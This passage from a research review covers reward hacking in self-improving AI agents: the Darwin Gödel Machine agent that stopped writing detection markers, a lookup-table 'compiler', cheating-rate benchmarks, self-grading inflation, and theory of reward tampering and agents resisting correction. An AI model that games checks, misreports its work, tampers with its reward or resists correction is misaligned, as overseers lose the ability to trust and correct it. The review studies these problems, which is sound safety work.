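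*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses this with a form of difference reward, which compares the team's result with the result when one agent is absent. The researchers tested it on mathematics problems with two agents, one that thinks about the problem and one that solves it. Explicit credit often improved the team's results, but the gains varied between models and problem sets. The researchers also let agents rate themselves and each other. The external result remained the dominant part of the reward, which limits how much an agent can gain by overrating itself.

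Comparing a conversation with and without one agent can be misleading, because removing the agent leaves the others working from text they would not normally see. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead generates several alternative messages from the same agent at the same point, and continues the conversation from each one until the final reward. It contrasts this with a method that scores each alternative immediately and continues only from the highest-scoring one, which could discard a message whose benefit comes later.

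Following every alternative to the end takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. For example, testing four alternatives for each of 20 messages means continuing the conversation 80 times. There is also still little research on such teams. Of the 69 papers on credit assignment that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers, only six concern multiple agents.

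Some methods use Shapley values, which average what a part adds over every order in which the parts could have joined. These values always add up to the total result, so they are a natural way to divide it, but they can still be a poor reward for training. The ten users of the channel are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 2, the same equal share that made all ten join.

*Optimas* (2025) gives each component its own learned reward. The reward is aligned if it ranks any two of the component's outputs in the same order as the whole system's expected results with them. Optimas estimates those results by sampling, and it updates a component's reward before tuning that component because the right ranking depends on the current setup of the rest of the system. For example, a summariser might need to write long summaries for a weak model but short ones for its stronger replacement,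 and a reward learned before the switch would still favour long ones. Updating the rewards addresses this directly but requires new samples as the system changes. Each learned reward is also a proxy, so a component may exploit the reward's errors between updates, much as the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited their reward models.

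## Reward hacking in self-improving AI agents

Eurisko's heuristic H59 raised its worth by adding its name to a record of discoveries. About four decades later, an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a test for hallucinated tool use by removing the logging of the special tokens that the test relied on.

### A perfect score from missing markers

The researchers wanted to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind the system. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as plain text without calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a log in which the model reported that six unit tests had passed, although it had never run them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, such invented logs became part of the model's later input, so it went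 on to treat its code as tested.

The researchers asked the system to solve this problem and replaced the usual benchmark score with a measure of how well an agent avoided invented tool calls. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

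To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it actually used a tool. A checker searched the model's text for these markers, because a marker there meant the model was imitating a tool call. The agents couldn't see the checker while they rewrote themselves, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

Over 150 iterations, the best agent that did not game the checker scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried ways of deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had stopped writing the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checker found none, even when the model invented tool calls. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer could mistake for routine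 tidying.

The perfect score did not reveal the hack, which the researchers found because the system records every change to every agent's code. They also report that agents hacked the score less often when the checker was hidden from them. But the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, and hiding the checker did not protect that log. Sakana AI writes that this kind of hack happened "in some cases" and gives no rate.

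The gains in the system's main experiments look more genuine. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. That was about twice the starting agent's score and close to that of the agent developed on Polyglot. The improvement carried over less well in the other direction, as the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent.

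### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how often visible gains do not reflect real improvement. Four researchers at Weco AI, a company that develops such agents, wrote the study and later reprinted it in full in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Their agent edited a piece of code, measured the result and chose which version to build on, for 100 steps. They tested three language models in five settings, with three trials per task, for a total of about 2,400 runs.

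In 43 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one neural network operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured how fast a full model trained with it. In ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the researchers scored it on all of them.

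A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the real one. The agents hacked the reward in 73.8 per cent of KernelBench runs and 46.8 per cent of ALE-Bench runs.

Some of these kernels were probably exploits. The researchers mention edits that switch off the gradients a model needs for learning, or that work only for a few input sizes. But the definition also covers legitimate speedups. If a kernel takes up 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1.005 times as fast, a gain that timing noise can easily hide. The percentages therefore measure how often visible gains failed to carry over, whether or not cheating was the cause.

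Reward hacking on KernelBench increased with more optimisation, from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The abstract calls this figure the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes it as the gap between success on the visible score and success on the real one, which may be why it ends below 73.8. The researchers suggest that early steps use up most of the legitimate improvements and later steps increasingly find exploits. Noise could also explain part of the rise, since a search that keeps the best of 100 timings will tend to keep ones that were fast by chance. Either explanation would make gains found late in a search less trustworthy than those found early.

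They also tried a remedy in which the model reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into its later prompts, but the visible score stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of runs with reward hacking.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
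| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15 per cent of steps helped but reviewing 10 or 20 per cent did not, for no obvious reason. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench results come from only ten problems and varied a lot between trials, so the increase may be partly chance. Still, a designer couldn't use this table to choose a setting for a third benchmark.

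### Programs that pass the tests they can see

SpecBench applies the same idea to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

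gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Larger programs had larger gaps between visible and held-out pass rates. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap and often made the worst cases worse.

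The most blatant exploit came from a task to build a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search selected programs by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table.

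Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although they accept that it wasn't deliberate.

That broad definition helps explain why weaker models had larger gaps, even though Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more. A weak model may fail the held-out tests because it can't build a working system. Its gap then reflects a lack of skill that the visible tests were too easy to expose.

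The same paper also reports results for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a different collection of tests. Nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench, and it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests but 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own test collection never included. So a gap of 14.5 percentage points can appear on this task without any optimisation against the visible tests. The autonomous agents had a far larger median gap of 55 points.

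Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but it increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points and made little difference to several others. Better tests seem to help when the agent could do the task but had no incentive to, but they don't help much when the task is too hard for it.

### Loopholes that users found

AlphaEvolve, which improves programs through repeated edits by language models, can't modify the function that evaluates its results, but its users still regularly had to deal with reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another found that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length"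 meant. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program supplies.

A separate AI critic checked each experiment for known loopholes before the experiment started. It caught many common ones, but new ones kept appearing during the search. The mathematicians therefore began with short runs, looked at the resulting constructions and pictures, tightened the evaluation and started again. They could usually recognise a fake result because they knew the mathematics, an advantage an automatic outer loop doesn't have.

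Users sometimes had to loosen the score as well. In a problem about cutting all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible, giving credit only for complete solutions did not guide the search. Partial credit would help, but the user warned that cutting 99 per cent of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all. The study relies on interviews and messages and gives no rate of reward hacking. Many of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AlphaEvolve.

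A hack can also do damage after somebody has caught it, if later agents can still read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

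Many self-improving systems, including the Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines, reuse earlier attempts, as Vaid's agents did. Vaid's agents did not rewrite themselves, but if the results carry over, self-improving systems should give a hack a low score and also remove it from the material that later agents read.

### AIDE² and separate scores for the two loops

Reward hacking fell during self-improvement in AIDE², a system that Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built at Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. Each loop uses a different score:

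1. The research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries, and searches until it has spent a fixed amount of money on that task.
2. It picks one solution to submit.
3. The outer loop scores that solution on private data and averages the results over all tasks.
4. It keeps the rewritten agent only if this average beats that of the best agent so far.

The fixed budget covers both using the language model and running the solutions. Without it, a rewrite could raise the average just by making the agent spend more. A private score determines whether a rewrite is kept, so the research agent cannot optimise for that score directly.

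In the eight-day main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Separating the public and private scores seems to have mattered. Across three runs, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, and a loop that used that score would probably have accepted many of them.

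The private score is hidden from the research agent, but the outer loop receives it after every rewrite. For the outer loop it is therefore also a proxy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one falsely accepted rewrite could derail the rest of the run, so they tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in selection. It beat the starting agent on all four, and it matched or beat the company's own hand-built agent.

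Many studies omit such checks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. It found that 60 per cent tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22 per cent evaluated two or more repeat runs of the whole loop. Better acceptance rules may also help. Chen and colleagues describe a method called REUSE, which limits the errors that come from reusing the same tests. In live experiments, the share of falsely accepted changes was as high as 20.7 per cent with existing methods and zero with REUSE.

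### Why reward hacking fell

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on KernelBench because kernels were not among the tasks used for selection. Their definition differs from the one in their earlier study. They now count a kernel as a hack if it runs more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but then crashes in training or loses more than half of that speedup there. The table applies both definitions to invented results, taking "half" to mean half of the gain above 1.

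| Speed in isolation | Speed in training | Earlier study | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 1.00 times | Hack | Not a hack |
| 1.40 times | 1.10 times | Not a hack | Hack |
| 1.40 times | Crashes | Hack | Hack |

The AIDE² test also used a different language model and 20 steps instead of 100, so its rates can be compared with each other but not with the 73.8 per cent in the earlier study. SpecBench's gap is a difference between two pass rates, so it can't be compared with the rates from either test.

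The starting agent hacked the reward on 21 of the 38 test cases (55 per cent), an agent from the middle of the run on 15 (39 per cent), and the final agent on 12 (32 per cent). The hand-built agent also hacked it on 15. Each test case paired a kernel with a model to train. The drop from 21 cases to 12 is reasonably good evidence of a change, but the final agent hacked the reward on only three fewer cases than the hand-built one, which could easily be chance. These results all come from a single line of descent.

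Srikanth and colleagues say that these results don't identify which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent had several new features that might have contributed. Every coding prompt now included a reminder that a private test would score the solution and that the model should prefer robust approaches. The agent also explored a wider range of strategies and worked from much shorter prompts. A new rule against picking lucky high scores can't be responsible for the agent's choice of solutions, because it never changed that choice when the researchers replayed it on other held-out runs.

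Selection on private scores is another plausible cause, because it favours agents whose gains on public scores carry over to new data. The researchers could test this by running the same outer loop with selection on public scores and checking whether reward hacking still falls. They could test the other explanations by removing one feature at a time from the final agent. The paper reports neither experiment, so AIDE² shows that self-improvement can coincide with less reward hacking, but not how to reproduce the reduction.

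One accepted change affected the evaluation. A scoring script for one task crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair looks sensible, but it can also raise an agent's score without improving its solutions. Srikanth and colleagues could tell that the patch was harmless by reading it, which is also how Zhang and colleagues discovered the missing markers.

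### Cheating rates in late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the newest. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a public test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

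| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A kernel that is fast in isolation but slow in training wouldn't necessarily count as cheating, so these rates are again not comparable with those from KernelBench.

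Cheating rates vary so widely between models that the choice of model probably matters a great deal for a self-improving system. However, even a model that rarely cheats on a single run can be likely to cheat at least once during a long search. If an agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is about 55 per cent. If the chance per attempt is 4.1 per cent, that figure rises to over 98 per cent. If the cheat gets the highest score, a search that keeps the best result will keep the cheat, as happened with the lookup-table compiler. Real attempts aren't independent, and many tasks offer no easy way to cheat, so these figures only illustrate how selection can magnify a rare behaviour.

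### Whether less visible cheating means better aims

The measured rate of cheating can fall because a model is more inclined to do the task as intended, because it cheats less when there are signs that someone will check, or because it cheats in ways that the test misses.

Undetected cheating is a known problem for evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute warns more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by planting loopholes whose use is automatically detectable, as Efroni (2026) does for a set of coding and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal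 Bench*. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

Models' statements about cheating do not reliably predict their behaviour. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the five models in these tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards.

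The aims behind cheating matter because a model that learns to cheat may also misbehave in other ways. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A model with a low cheating rate may not have good aims, since an agent that wants only a high score has reason to behave well if it expects a thorough check.

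AIDE²'s prompts reminded the model that a private test would score its work. With that reminder, robust kernels don't show whether the model was optimising for fast training or only for a high score, because either aim would lead it to write them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the same agent's behaviour when it expects a hidden test and when it believes that only the visible score counts.

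If the reminder is what keeps reward hacking down, the improvement depends on a line of text that a self-improving system's outer loop can delete. A later rewrite could remove it to shorten the prompt, and the private score would reveal the harm only if the selection tasks happened to include a task worth hacking.

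## Systems that can change their own reward or evaluator

The reminder in AIDE²'s prompts is one of many things a self-improving system could delete. A system that can also rewrite its reward function or evaluator could make a high score trivial to reach. Whether it would have a reason to do so depends on how it judges the change.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an intelligent system normally has a reason to keep its goals unchanged. Suppose an agent wants to win at chess and could change itself to want something easier. It would judge that change by its current goal, and a future self that doesn't care about chess would win fewer games. Omohundro therefore expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification. He called such tendencies drives because they appear unless something counteracts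 them.

The argument assumes that the system has settled goals to protect. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a machine that is meant to play both chess and checkers and must decide how much each matters. Omohundro expected such a system to clarify its goals first.

There are also exceptions, for example when how other people treat an agent depends on its goals. An agent that others can blackmail may serve its present goals better by visibly changing itself to hate giving in, because then nobody gains by threatening it.

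### Three ways to value a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states the argument as theorems. In its model, every action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by γ.

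Whether the agent misuses this power depends on how it calculates the value of an action at step t. In the table, hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after step k. E is the expected value, and each sum runs over every step k from t onwards.

| Agent | Value of an action | Utility function that judges step k | Policy expected to act at step k |
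|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)] | The one it will have then | Its current one |
| Ignorant | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | Its current one | Its current one |
| Realistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | Its current one | The one it will have then |

The ignorant and realistic agents have the same formula but expect different futures, because only the realistic agent takes into account that it will act differently after modifying itself.

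Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the latest reward, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, normal play earns 0.6 per step on average, and an agent that no longer optimised its chess play would earn 0.1. If the agent can send the command along with a normal move, the three agents value their options as follows.

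| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command because it then expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible. Theorem 14 shows more generally that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, whatever has happened so far. After the switch, how well the agent plays no longer affects its utility. In the worst case, its only remaining goals are to survive and to keep its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop.

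The ignorant agent expects the command to make no difference, because it assumes its current policy will keep choosing the moves. According to Theorem 15, it assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It may therefore ruin itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

The realistic agent predicts that its future self will stop trying to win. By its current utility function, replacing that function is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so it doesn't send the command. By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will perform just as well by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches.

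The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy chose a successor that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, this choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor.

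The theorem still allows useful changes, such as making the code run faster. The Gödel machine likewise evaluates each rewrite by its current utility function.

Hibbard's earlier result showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This is a weaker guarantee because the ignorant agent also has such a policy, yet some of its optimal policies are harmful.

A self-tuning system can resemble one of these agents without calculating any such values. Suppose an outer loop rewrites a worker and its evaluator together, scores the old and new versions with their own evaluators, and keeps the version with the higher score. That loop selects changes as the hedonistic agent does. If it scored both versions with the old evaluator, it would be closer to the realistic agent.

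### Tampering with inputs and resisting correction

Everitt and colleagues point out that Theorem 16 doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its inputs. The chess agent could alter the program that reports the state of the game so that it sends a reward of 1 after every move. The agent would keep its original utility function, and the plan would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 under that function, compared with 6 for normal play. A realistic agent would therefore choose to tamper.

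Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that this incentive is general. Wireheading is another name for reward tampering, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own pleasure centres instead of seeking food. Suppose tampering is always possible and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while ordinary work gives an average reward of at most r < 1. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works for one step and then tampers collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r.

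That difference doesn't depend on γ. If r is 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 by doing a step of honest work, whether it looks one step ahead or a thousand. Short horizons therefore don't protect against tampering that takes a single step, though they do protect against hacks that need preparation.

One possible defence is to make the agent's utility depend on its whole history, including its own actions, instead of only on the latest reward. A designer could then give no credit for rewards obtained by tampering, but would first have to specify what counts as tampering.

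The realistic agent also resists correction, so its goal preservation is desirable only to the extent that its goals are. If the designers got the original utility function wrong and try to replace it, the agent will count the replacement as a loss, for the same reason that it refuses to send the chess command. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that is supposed to revise its utility function as it learns what people want has a reason to stop learning, and that an agent that sometimes explores at random has a reason to remove the exploration, which usually lowers its expected utility.

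### Self-modification by imperfect agents

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model but give the agent one of four imperfections. They ask how much value the agent could have lost by step t, measured from that step onwards.

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
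|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discount factor too low | Constant, set by the two discount factors | See below |

No agent in the example could collect more than 10, so an agent that chooses imperfectly can lose everything. The loss can grow exponentially only if the agent's choices are imperfect.

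The growth comes from discounting. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 today also tolerates any later loss that discounts to 0.01 now. At γ = 0.9, it may therefore accept a self-modification that causes a loss of 0.68 after 40 steps. An agent that couldn't modify itself would still choose an action within 0.01 of the best at that step, but the modified agent may not. The possible loss grows faster with heavier discounting. At γ = 0.99, it takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

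The losses from the other three imperfections don't grow, because the agent still makes the best choice given its slightly wrong knowledge, and so rejects any modification it expects to be harmful.

A constant loss can still be very large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. One option gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, while another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent values them at 5.2 and 4.8 and takes the first. With the correct discount factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. This loss comes from the agent's original discount factor, since self-modification doesn't make the agent more short-sighted.

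These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. Their model also lets the agent make any modification and gives people no way to correct it. However, real systems never choose perfectly, and a system with several imperfections can decline exponentially if imperfect choice is one of them. The result on wrong utility functions is useful only when the error per step is small, and the score in the boat race was wrong by far more than that.

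### Models that grade their own work

Current systems can rarely rewrite a utility function, but developers often let language models judge their own work. Africa and Ting tested what happens when that judgement becomes the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the reward came from an external score. In another, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

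When Llama's own grades determined its reward, its average reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the external score stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. A large part of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that the models showed even without an incentive. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

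The researchers gave the models in this experiment direct control of the reward, so the models didn't need to break into anything. The results show that training will lead models to exploit such control, but not that they would seek it out. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether a company deploys them.

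### Judges that see only the work

A separate judge removes the direct incentive to inflate grades, but it may lack the information it needs. Park and Choi asked a language-model agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach counted the sign-ups. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change: the agent's own verdict, the verdict of a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and the simulator's count. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run.

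| What decided | Accepted changes that didn't help (%) | Best sign-up count reached | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All versions started from a count of about 33. The last row has to be zero because that version kept a change only if the count rose. The stronger model was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could bloat the page, yet it accepted 40 per cent of the harmful or useless changes and rejected 38 per cent of the helpful ones. In one case it approved a new banner and a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23.

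The same judge made no mistakes when the researchers switched to a task whose requirements anyone could check by reading the page, such as having exactly three steps. The judge could evidently assess pages carefully, but it could not determine from the files how visitors would react. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each version only three times and used only one agent model.

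A judge can fail if the system trains against it, even when the answer can be worked out from the question. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, up from 72 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

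A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers at the start and 89 per cent at the end, so the wrong answers had become more convincing and the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't diverge from accuracy. Freezing an evaluator keeps its standard fixed, but a system can still learn which wrong answers it accepts.

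The possible damage has a limit. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At an accuracy of about 0.2, the gap could be at most 0.8, and it reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84, and the gap was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. Self-improving systems are therefore most exposed to a large gap on the tasks they can't yet do well, where improvement is also most valuable.

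Adding judges helped little. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers in its best run, even though all three had to agree. Training against the panel's verdict raised its acceptance rate for wrong answers from 41 to 73 per cent.

The judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained a model using a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

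This fix works only for problems that have a definite final answer and that the judge can solve. In a programming test, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it committed to a solution first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own also rejects correct answers to problems it can't solve, so it can't reward a system for surpassing the judge.

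### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

If a fixed evaluator eventually stops being useful, one option is to let the evaluator improve too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, do this under an outside check. Their system extends the search of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each entry in its archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge work, and a meta agent that can rewrite them all. The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

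1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the work of every task agent.
2. The system also develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as proofs that people have graded or patches that have passed or failed a set of tests.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the labels. A tie keeps the old one.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest. It scores earlier agents again only if the search returns to them.

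Erasing the old scores matters because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. When the researchers kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

To avoid promoting an evaluator that was merely lucky, the system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results so far. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, so the system prefers one that is right on 70 of 100, which gets about 0.62.

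The researchers prove a limit on how much a replacement can hurt. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the whole labelled set, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If η is 0.03, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.75 could score 0.78 and replace one with a true accuracy of 0.80 that scored 0.77. The loss of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.06. Such losses can't build up over many replacements as long as earlier evaluators remain candidates, because the limit is measured from the best candidate. If the system tests every candidate on the whole labelled set, η is zero and every replacement is an improvement on those labels.

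The table compares the best agents from this system with those from a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests |
| Polyglot, 166 held-out tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
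| Writing olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The lead in programming is two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, which is weak evidence of a better agent. The gain in paper writing is much larger, and was nearly as large at equal search cost. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run, but without it the acceptance rates are still about 44 and 26 per cent. The proof result is less secure. Without the grader that developed alongside the prover, the system scored 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the search with fixed evaluators and 4.08 for a human-designed prover.

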